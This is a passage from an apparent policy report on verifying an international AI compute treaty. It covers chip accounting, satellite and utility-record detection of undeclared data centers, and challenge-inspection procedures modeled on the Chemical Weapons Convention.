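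Resale can push the error in the other direction. If a company sells 50,000 chips and both the seller and the buyer declare them, D is 50,000 too high and U is 50,000 too low, which would hide 50,000 chips that were missing. The same could happen if a cloud company and its customer both declared the chips the customer rents. The duplicates would show up in a list of serial numbers but not in totals alone.

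### Whose chips are missing?

A world balance can show that 500,000 chips are missing, but it cannot show which country they are in, let alone which building. A verifier could get closer by drawing up a separate balance for each country. Production is then replaced by

domestic production + imports − exports,

and the verifier subtracts that country's retirements and declarations as before. Customs records can supply the imports and exports. From such records and production data, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

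National totals are much less certain than the world total, as estimates for China show. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher estimate of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of a world total of 20 million, because it includes smuggled chips and chips abroad that Chinese users rent through the cloud. Its 90% range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million, a gap of 3 million H100-equivalents, or thirty clusters of 100,000 H100s. An agreement would have to state whether a country declares the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own or the chips they use, and the verifier would have to calculate the balance on the same basis.

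Smuggling accounts for part of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. In a world balance, these chips count as produced and appear missing unless their new owners declare them. In national balances, they cause two errors, because China's import records omit them and the country they passed through still seems to have them.

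Production totals are harder still to establish for a country that makes its own chips. Huawei's Ascend chips, which made up about 6% of the chips sold in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain from Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold 150,000 of its main model, the Ascend 910C, in each quarter of 2025. It gives a range of 125,000 to 175,000 but warns against taking that range too literally. If sales were at the top of the range all year, Huawei would have sold 100,000 more chips than estimated, with the capacity of about 77,000 H100s.

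A verifier can check a declaration of imported chips against the foreign seller's records, but the government that declares domestic chips may also control the factory and its books. The verifier would then need inspectors inside the factory, or at least records of the foreign machines and materials the factory uses. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule that untracked factories must stop production would close this gap in principle, but probably only a state that had already agreed to let inspectors into its chip factories would accept it.

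## Can undeclared data centers be detected from outside?

Foreign satellites can photograph a country's territory even if its government keeps inspectors out of its chip factories. Large data centers stand out in these photographs because they need so much cooling and electrical equipment. Data centers below about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, start to look like hospitals or supermarkets. Electricity records, permits and purchases can provide further clues, mostly in countries that let outsiders see them.

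### What satellites can see

The chips are indoors, so analysts look for the equipment around the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organization maps AI data centers, describes three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, sit on the roof or beside the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along its sides. A substation connects the site to the power grid. The details vary by country. For example, substations in China are often inside a building.

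Recognizing these features requires sharp images. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, pixels should be no more than 50 cm across, and the small fans on some cooling units show up clearly only below 30 cm. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data center with 10,000 H100s has a footprint of about 2,000 square meters, which would fill only about 20 of those pixels. That might be enough to detect construction, but not to tell what is being built.

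Sharper commercial satellite images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at the lowest price, imaging a country the size of China once would cost more than $140 million. Anyone without a government's satellites therefore needs some idea of where to look.

A data center typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and analysts can learn a lot from images of the construction. The Federation of American Scientists traced the progress of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and a free satellite image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground. In April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August.

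The images were useful for testing claims about a known site, but they would have been less useful for discovering it. In May 2024, before any announcement, they showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which could have belonged to almost any project. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations are unknown, which is the most important task for checking whether declarations are complete.

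Once a verifier suspects a particular building, old images can show what it looked like before it had a roof, sometimes including how the racks would be arranged. These images may be especially useful for sites that predate an agreement, because the builders had less reason to expect anyone to look.

Ordinary images reveal little about whether the equipment is running, but infrared images can help because they record heat. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run and need cooling around the clock. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. But the site is one of the largest in the United States and its location was already known, so the image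 does little to show how small a site SatVu could find. A bitcoin mine also gives off the same kind of heat as an AI cluster.

Some data centers have their own gas power plants, and the exhaust is another clue. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* reports the first measurement of these emissions from space.

The 2026 paper uses data from TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument, to detect pollution from the plant that powers Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis. The data center had about 770,000 GPUs and drew nearly 1 GW. Each TEMPO pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km, and the plant is about 1.5 km from the data center, so the plume can be used to identify an area but not a specific building. TEMPO provides hourly coverage of the contiguous United States, so a verifier would need another instrument to check China.

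Underground sites would show fewer of these signs, though analysts can look for the digging. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that underwater sites are a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty, and that they would be most visible during construction and maintenance.

### Mapping data centers from public sources

Epoch AI's map shows that outsiders can identify AI data centers without secret intelligence. It covered 13 US sites at its launch in November 2025, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and 75 sites on three continents by August 2026, according to *AI Data Centers*. The current total is 96 sites, with 15.1 GW of power capacity for computing equipment, an average of 157 MW per site.

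Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 these sites held 46% of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A year earlier the estimate was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The older figure was a share of all computing power chipmakers had delivered, including chips not yet installed, so the two are not quite comparable. Even so, the capacity at mapped sites seems to have grown faster than the world's stock of chips.

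The search usually starts with a lead from the news, a company announcement, social media or an existing database. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers scanned images of the county, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. Sometimes they also find sites they weren't looking for. While searching for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. This is encouraging because a verifier would also want to find sites that nobody had mentioned.

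To estimate a site's size, the researchers count its cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher on the project, told 404 Media that cooling is a useful guide to power, which in turn indicates computing capacity and cost. The calculation is

power for computing = number of cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. The capacity per unit comes from a statistical model based on the type of cooling, the floor space of each unit, and the number and size of its fans. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, while figures in a permit work out to about 212 MW.

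Most estimates will not be that close. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate. When Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it had tuned the model on the same data, so errors at new sites could be larger. Another analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

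For the undeclared 30 MW site in the earlier example, a factor of 1.4 means an estimate between about 21 and 42 MW. That is accurate enough to show that the site is far too big to leave out of a declaration. An estimate with the same margin of error would not reveal 10,000 extra H100s at a site declared at 100 MW, because the resulting 110 MW is well within that margin.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. The model first estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centers lack the most useful clue, obvious fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space.

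Estimating computing capacity from power adds more uncertainty. If Epoch AI does not know which chips a site contains, it infers them from what the owner was buying at the time. That won't work if the owner is unknown, as it may well be for an undeclared site. A 30 MW site could have about 30,000 H100-equivalents if it used H100s, or about 42,000 if it used GB200s. The Federation of American Scientists cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that it is hard to determine power use, chip types or chip numbers from satellite images. Their view now looks too pessimistic about power, but their doubts about chips are still reasonable.

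The chance of finding an undeclared site could be higher or lower than 46%. The project gives priority to large data centers, covers the United States best and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so more effort would find many of the missing ones. But the sites on the map mostly belong to companies that announce their projects and apply for permits, and a state with a secret site would avoid doing either if it could.

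Epoch AI acknowledges that it will miss some obscure sites, and that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. The 30 MW site would be one of these smaller data centers. An experienced analyst with a good image would probably recognize it, but might never have a reason to look there.

### Electricity, permits and purchases

AI data centers tend to use large amounts of electricity steadily, day and night, whereas demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls. A utility can search its records for customers with this pattern, but the search will also find aluminum smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of about 75 MW each. With a threshold of 10 MW, electricity records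 can produce a list of candidates but cannot show which ones have AI chips. With a threshold of 1 MW, the list would also include hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses.

The method also requires access to the records. A government can require utilities on its own territory to hand them over, so the method is well suited to catching a company that has left a site out of its declaration. A rival state is much less likely to share its records, and the verifier would have to consider whether any it did share were complete.

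Utility records may also miss data centers that generate their own power. Epoch AI expects nearly all large sites to connect to the grid eventually, but some start with gas turbines, which are visible from above. The older Colossus site in Memphis had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Observers found the discrepancy without access to the site, but they needed the permit to compare with the photographs.

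Permits can also lead analysts to sites they don't know about. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so US data centers normally need air quality permits, which list the number and capacity of the generators. The applications sometimes include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. For the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, Epoch AI collected six estimates of total power per building from various sources, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

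US companies often try to keep their data center plans quiet, with limited success. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that no public list of planned data centers exists and that developers often work through obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. Cleanview still identified more than 500 projects. It could not expect to do as well in a country that keeps permits secret, and a military site might leave no public paperwork anywhere.

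Purchases leave records as well. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post, proposes pooling scattered information to find hidden data centers, much as banks look for money laundering. The post describes a tool that the author's acquaintances in Ukraine built to query the government's public procurement website, in order to estimate the country's computing capacity. A verifier could extend this idea to companies that sell chillers, transformers and generators. A delivery of cooling equipment for 30 MW to an address with no declared data center would be worth a closer look. Most such deliveries would have ordinary explanations, though, because factories and hospitals buy the same equipment.

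### How small a site can outsiders find?

Much of the public evidence on detection from outside comes from *Data Center Classifier*, a program Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every test facility above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). They don't say how many facilities were above 10 MW, and they don't give the false positive rate, the share of ordinary buildings that the program mistook for data centers.

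A perfect score is hard to interpret without knowing how many large facilities Clymer tested and how many other buildings the method wrongly flagged. If Clymer tested only five large facilities, a perfect score would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. With 50 facilities, the lower bound would be 94%. A program that flagged every building with large cooling equipment might also find all the large data centers, but it would flag a huge number of other buildings too.

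The result for small sites is also uncertain, because missing all four is consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 53%. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten combine this test with information about cooling equipment and power use to judge what outsiders could find at four sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible outside | Without deliberate concealment | With deliberate concealment |
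|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling and electrical equipment | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but a hidden site cannot be ruled out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | A hidden site cannot be ruled out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
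| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign from outside | No distinctive sign from outside |

Data centers with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents are harder to detect, mainly because of how they are cooled. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers next to a 2,000-square-meter building is suspicious. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, operators usually choose air-cooled chillers, which are common on mid-sized buildings. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container, and 43% of US commercial buildings have the kind of air conditioner it needs.

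Aerial photographs show more detail, but they still show only the outside of the building, and a state can close its airspace. Instruments that pick up vibrations or electromagnetic signals have to be near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study. The study shows that sites of that size can be detected, but smaller ones may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have methods that don't appear in open research. They also say their estimates for deliberate concealment are very uncertain. Neither they nor Clymer tested detection against someone trying to hide a data center, so the last column of the table is based on judgment rather than measurement.

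The limit also depends more on power than on chips. According to Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so a 10 MW site with similar equipment would have nearly 12,000.

Satellites can find sites of 10,000 H100s with some confidence, but whether that is good enough depends on what the agreement forbids. Running 8-bit calculations at half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take a little over three years to reach the 10^27 FLOP limit that Miotti and Aguirre propose. They would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about 28 hours. The treaty's declaration threshold is 16 H100s, 625 times smaller than the sites satellites can find. Satellite images could help enforce looser limits, but to enforce the treaty's limits a verifier would have to rely mostly on chip records and people.

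### Why images need a second source

Even a very accurate search produces many false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a verifier screens satellite images of one million buildings, ten of which are undeclared data centers. The software finds all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. The verifier now has about 10,010 flagged buildings, and only one in a thousand is an undeclared data center. Visiting all of them would take more than three years at the IAEA's pace of about 2,900 inspections a year.

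A second source can shorten the list. If a check of electricity records also identifies all ten sites and wrongly flags 1% of the remaining buildings, about 100 false alarms are left, and about one flagged building in 11 is a real site. An analyst could study 110 buildings one by one, using sharper images, old photographs of the construction and any permits.

Combining the two sources works this well only if their errors are unrelated. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and electricity use as independent, but that seems optimistic. A cold-storage warehouse has a lot of cooling equipment and uses power around the clock, so both sources could wrongly flag it. If 20% of the buildings that the images wrongly flag also look suspicious in the electricity records, 2,000 false alarms remain instead of 100.

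Requiring two sources to agree also misses more real sites. If each source finds 80% of them and their misses are unrelated, the two together flag only 64%, or about six of the ten. The verifier could instead investigate every building that either source flags, which would catch 96% of the real sites but leave nearly 20,000 false alarms. Missing a hidden data center is probably worse than spending an analyst's time on a false alarm, so it makes sense to start with a long list and narrow it with quick checks before anyone requests a visit.

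Chip records can help verifiers decide how thoroughly to search for undeclared data centers. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* argues that a verifier could compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the declared chips, then use satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution. Verifiers would have to rely more on searching for buildings to find chips that were sold before anyone recorded their serial numbers.

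A building that looks suspicious in both the images and the electricity records could still be a bitcoin mine. Outside evidence may not be enough to tell whether it is an AI data center, and the verifier would then have to ask for access to a site the owner never declared.

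## What could challenge inspections add?

Satellite pictures and electricity records may convince a verifier that a building is probably an undeclared data center, but someone has to look inside to confirm it. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any suspected site, declared or not, at another party's request. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for such visits, although no country requested one in the convention's first 28 years. The challenge inspections in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues are modeled on those rules.

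### The chemical convention's timetable

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state, but not the OPCW's own staff, demand a challenge inspection at any place that another member controls. The accuser may first ask for an explanation, which the accused must give within ten days, but the accuser can also demand an inspection without asking. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), a record of a workshop at which 28 experts worked through an imaginary inspection, warns that asking first could give a violator time to remove evidence.

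The request goes to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council. It has to name the country and describe the site and the suspected violation, but the exact location can come later. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A member that abstains or misses the meeting therefore helps the inspection go ahead.

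The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the remaining deadlines. The host must be told the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. If they land exactly 12 hours later, the latest times for an undeclared site are as follows.

| Hours after the host learns the location | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The inspectors land at the agreed point of entry |
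| 24 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 48 | The host brings the inspectors to the perimeter, and they start watching the exits |
| 120 | The host lets the inspectors in |
| 204 | The inspectors leave, unless the host agrees to an extension |

The host thus has up to five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry. At a declared chemical plant it would have only about 39 hours, because the inspectors must reach the plant within 24 hours of landing and enter it within another three. The longer wait at undeclared sites has some justification, since a government may need time to work out who owns the place, find a map and secure unrelated secrets, according to Tucker. But it also gives the host the most time to prepare at the sites where inspectors would most want surprise.

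For the first 24 hours, nobody has to record what leaves. For the next 24, the host can record departures itself. Tucker reports that the OPCW considers this arrangement "utterly lacking in credibility". After that, the inspectors can watch the exits for up to three days before they go in. They may look inside departing trucks, subject to managed access, but may not search people or their personal cars.

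The host can also delay the inspection by disputing the perimeter. The perimeter it proposes instead must include the whole area the accuser asked for, but a larger area may keep the inspectors further from the important buildings and give them more places to search. If the two sides cannot agree within 72 hours, the host's perimeter becomes final.

Once inside, the inspectors have 84 hours. The host must allow as much access as it can, but it may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit the inspectors to some rooms of their choice. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is there.

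In the workshop's imaginary case, 30 inspectors visited a chemical complex with about 50 buildings. The host sent the workers home, opened only five of a laboratory's 15 rooms and refused to let the inspectors sample some drums. The inspectors found no banned chemicals but left with several questions unanswered. The host demanded compensation. If one of the 15 rooms had contained the evidence, five random picks would have had a one in three chance of including it. Some experts thought the inspectors should have walked past all 15 rooms with the doors open before choosing five.

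### Why has nobody asked for one?

As of July 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). By 2002, though, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the Director-General expressed great concern about the growing number of alleged chemical attacks.

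No government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria's chemical attacks after it joined the convention are strong evidence against the explanation that the threat of an inspection has deterred cheating. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) discussed requesting one after a 2018 attack on Douma that killed about 43 people, but no government did so.

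Governments also had gentler options. The OPCW says members asked it for other kinds of missions instead, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Members have also used the clarification procedure. On 5 March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent a joint request for clarification, and Russia responded eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). These options work well if the host government wants help or is willing to explain itself, but they are a poor substitute for entering a building that it wants to keep closed.

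Tucker describes several political risks for the accuser. The accuser has to give the council some of its evidence, which will probably leak and could expose an intelligence source. The accused may demand an inspection in return. Many countries would take a request without private talks beforehand as an insult. And if the inspectors found nothing convincing, future violators would have less to fear.

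Challenge inspections also face practical obstacles. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter their country, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies that inspectors could use. These gaps would delay an inspection, but they hardly explain why nobody has asked for one.

The political explanation seems the strongest, and each year without a challenge inspection makes the first one a bigger event. The workshop's participants thought that one or two inspections a year would be healthy. An AI agreement would probably need to make challenge inspections ordinary from the beginning, before a serious accusation arises.

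### Special inspections and the test ban

The IAEA's special inspections have been almost as rare. The agency can ask for one if the information it gets from a state and from routine inspections is not enough for it to do its job. It carried out one in Romania in 1992, at the invitation of a new government that wanted to expose its predecessor's activities.

The real test of special inspections came in North Korea. After samples showed that the country's plutonium declaration was false, IAEA Director General Hans Blix formally requested a special inspection of the two suspected waste sites in February 1993. The agency's board looked at American satellite pictures of the sites and called on North Korea to give access without delay. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military. On 1 April the board found it in violation of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN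 Security Council.

The Security Council urged North Korea to comply but did not force it to. In 1994, the United States and North Korea made a deal that froze the North's plutonium production and put off the inspection for years. The request produced strong evidence of bad faith and indirectly led to the freeze, but it did not establish how much plutonium was missing.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a different procedure for suspected underground explosions. A member can request an inspection using data from the treaty's sensor network or the member's own national technical means. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve, so an abstention counts against the inspection instead of for it. Inspectors can search up to 1,000 square kilometers for as long as 130 days, because seismic data may not show exactly where the explosion was. A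 suspected data center would be at a known location, so inspectors would need much less time. The treaty has never taken effect, and its inspectors have only carried out exercises.

### Three inspections or seven

An earlier attempt at a complete nuclear test ban failed partly over how many inspections to allow. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year on Soviet territory, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about other things, such as how inspections would work. Inspections were valuable because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also created opportunities for spying. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, applies the dispute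 to AI.

Daley argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. He expects the same problem with AI and thinks solving one part of it can make another worse. For example, better software for analyzing inspection data would catch more violations, but it would also reveal more about the host's secrets, which would give the host a reason to allow less access.

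The number of inspections matters, but how much depends on the list of suspicious buildings. In the earlier example, satellite images and electricity records left about 110 suspicious buildings, of which ten were undeclared data centers. If a verifier picks buildings at random from that list, three inspections have about a 25% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and seven have about a 50% chance. If further work cuts the list to 20 buildings without losing any of the ten, three inspections have an 89% chance, which is higher than the chance with seven inspections from the longer list.

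In their paper on verifying AI agreements, Baker and colleagues regard challenge inspections only as a supplement to stronger methods, because somebody has to identify a suspicious site before anyone can inspect it. If a 5 MW cluster looks like a cold-storage warehouse from outside and nobody talks about it, the right to inspect any building in the country will not help inspectors find it.

A yearly quota could still solve part of the chemical convention's problem. If each side had five inspections a year and everyone expected it to use them, a request would not have to be a public accusation. A side without a strong suspicion could use its quota on doubtful cases, which would also give the inspectors practice. The quota would also keep a state from demanding a hundred visits just to disrupt its rival's companies. But a violator with more hidden sites than its rival has inspections could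 expect some of them to go uninspected, so the agreement should allow extra visits when the evidence is strong.

### Who would approve an AI inspection?

Scher and colleagues' draft gives the power to approve challenge inspections to an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council needs consensus for any proactive decision, which presumably includes sending inspectors, so any member could block an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council objects.

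By itself, the rule would let the United States and China each veto an inspection of its own territory, while countries outside the council would have no veto. The two governments could jointly send inspectors to a suspected site in a third country, but they most need reassurance about each other.

Scher and colleagues give the two governments so much control because they doubt that either would join an agreement against its security interests, and because they expect each to keep checking the other with its own intelligence services. They would combine those services' findings with chip supply records, power data, public sources and whistleblower reports to locate chips, so an inspection would be one of several checks. Still, a state is most likely to veto an inspection when it has something to hide. A small quota of inspections that the host could not veto would fit the draft's purpose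 better, although it might make the agreement harder to negotiate.

The draft also has to deal with Taiwan, which might not be able to join as a state even though TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips there. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open to routine and challenge inspections. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

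### A data center with five days' notice

Suppose an AI agreement copied the chemical convention's timetable, and a state used the agreement to demand access to the undeclared 30 MW site in the earlier example. The site has 30,000 H100s in 3,750 servers. Its operator learns on Monday morning that inspectors will land that evening.

The data would disappear first, because if the disks are encrypted, the operator can make them unreadable within seconds by deleting the keys. It can also send a copy of its work elsewhere without guards at the gate noticing. A one-terabyte model takes 80 seconds to send over a 100 Gbit/s connection. Even if the data were still there, the convention's rules would let the host log off the computers before the inspectors came in. Inspectors therefore could not count on learning what the chips had computed.

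Removing the chips takes longer. If three workers with a lift need half an hour to disconnect, remove and load one server, emptying the site would take 78 crews working around the clock for 24 hours, or 39 crews for 48 hours. The servers weigh about 480 tonnes, or nearly 100 truckloads at five tonnes each. This would be difficult to organize overnight, but a state that expected inspections could prepare for it and finish before the inspectors reached the gate. Until then, the state might have the only record of the trucks.

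A slower operator could use the exemption for personal cars. If 200 employees drove away at the end of each eight-hour shift with 20 chips each, all 30,000 chips would be gone within the three days that inspectors might spend watching the exits. The exemption may be tolerable when inspectors are looking for tonnes of chemicals, but it makes no sense for chips that fit in a backpack. Tucker notes that even a chemical plant could use the exemption to remove incriminating documents.

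An AI agreement would need a faster version of the procedure. Inspectors already based in the country for routine visits could reach most sites within hours and start watching the exits when the host receives the notice. They would need the right to scan every vehicle and bag that leaves. The accuser could also watch the site by satellite before revealing its location, and a hundred trucks leaving a supposed warehouse in one day would itself be evidence.

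Countries might still miss some deadlines for innocent reasons. In the United States, for instance, if a site's owner refuses to admit inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the government needs a criminal warrant, and a separate one for each owner if there are several. Since private companies own most data centers, the law implementing an AI agreement should settle this in advance, perhaps by making consent to inspection a condition for buying AI chips.

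If the inspectors arrive while the chips are still there, 84 hours is more than enough time to prove that the site is an AI data center. Tucker expects inspectors to spend eight hours a day inspecting and the rest on reports and sleep, which gives each of them 28 hours of inspection. At 15 minutes per server, ten pairs of inspectors could examine 1,120 servers in that time, and a few dozen would be enough.

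### What an empty building would show

If inspectors arrived too late to find the chips, they would still find a building designed for a large cluster, because much of the equipment around the chips is harder to remove.

| Evidence | Could the operator remove it within five days? | What inspectors could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Models, data and activity logs | Yes, within minutes | What the chips computed |
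| Chips and servers | Yes, with preparation and many workers | The exact number and type of chips |
| Racks, network cables and switches | Partly | Whether the site held an AI cluster, and roughly how large |
| Chillers, transformers and power lines | Hardly any of it | The most computing power the site could support |
| Electricity company's records | Only with the company's help | When the site was running, and at what load |
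| Suppliers' invoices and delivery records | Not the suppliers' own copies | What the operator bought, and when |

Inspectors could tell from the cables whether the building was a bitcoin mine, as the operator might claim. Bitcoin machines hardly communicate with one another, so slow connections are enough. A large AI cluster may have a 400 Gbit/s link for every chip. If inspectors found 30,000 such links leading to empty racks, they could estimate the number of missing chips with some confidence. An operator could remove the cables too, but that would take more time and leave fewer workers to move servers.

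Inspectors can find evidence in records that a hurried cleanup missed. Tucker recommends that they study purchase orders, invoices, log books and overtime sheets, both to check the host's account and to find new leads. For a data center, they could compare these with the electricity records. If the site drew a steady 30 MW for eight months and stopped on the day of the notice, the host's claim that it had never opened would be hard to believe.

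An AI inspectorate would need data center engineers, network specialists and auditors on its permanent staff for this kind of work. The OPCW did not recruit experts in computer forensics when the workshop met, and it could not add outside experts to an inspection team at short notice.

Failing to declare an empty building could also be a violation. If the agreement required closed facilities to be declared, as the IAEA does, inspectors would need to prove only what the building was for, even if nobody ever found the chips.

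Moving the chips also sets the violator back, because they can't be used until they are installed somewhere else. If the operator has no spare site, an inspection could stop a training run for months even if all the chips are gone before the inspectors arrive.

### Spying, false accusations and refusal

The most serious objection is that challenge inspections would become a cover for spying, since the accusing country chooses the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars that country's citizens from the inspection team. The country may send an observer if the host agrees, but the observer sees only what the host allows. These limits may not be enough. In a British practice inspection, the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined him to a small room, so he called a press conference and accused them of hiding something.

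The objection is stronger for military sites. An air base or a codebreaking center has secrets unrelated to AI, and a rival would want to use an inspection to learn them. But according to Tucker, Britain concluded from practice inspections at its own government sites that inspectors can have some form of access to any building, however sensitive. To rule out 10,000 H100s, inspectors may only need to look through each door for rows of racks, without touching anything or reading a screen.

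This works less well at sites with a legitimate reason to have many computers. The chemical convention lets the host cover computer equipment, which is reasonable when inspectors are looking for nerve gas. In a search for chips, the covered equipment could be the violation. An AI agreement should therefore require the host to let inspectors identify the hardware or measure its power use. At a military site, that would reveal how much computing power the military has there. Governments that consider this too sensitive would probably refuse to declare their military clusters, so negotiators would have to settle how to treat those clusters before discussing inspections.

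False accusations seem easier to handle. After each inspection, the OPCW's council has to consider whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, whether the accuser should pay some of the costs. A quota would further limit abuse. Inspections would also tend to give clearer results than in the chemical workshop's example, because a hall full of bitcoin machines or frozen food does not look like an AI cluster. An innocent company could keep its computers running during the inspection and might welcome a report that cleared it.

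A powerful state could refuse an inspection, as North Korea did with much less power. A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation when innocent states rarely refuse. Suppose that outside evidence gives a 20% chance that a building is an undeclared data center, and that violators refuse 80% of requests. If innocent states refuse only 10% of requests, a refusal raises the chance of a violation to about 67%. If they refuse 60%, perhaps to protect military secrets, it raises the chance only to 25%.

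A refusal is therefore most informative if inspections are common, the rules protect secrets well and honest states nearly always agree. A quota that both sides used every year would also help. The agreement should treat a missed deadline as a refusal, because a state that wants to avoid blame for refusing is more likely to stall, for example by claiming to have lost the keys or arguing about the perimeter, than to say no.

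If a state refuses an inspection, someone has to act on the refusal. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences. Scher and colleagues would start enforcement with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and would allow states to go further and disrupt dangerous AI development. Such threats are much more credible against a small country than against the United States or China. If one of those two refused an inspection, the most realistic response would be for the other to stop keeping its own commitments. That would deter a state that values the agreement, but not one that has decided it can win the AI race in secret.

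## What could whistleblowers and staff interviews add?

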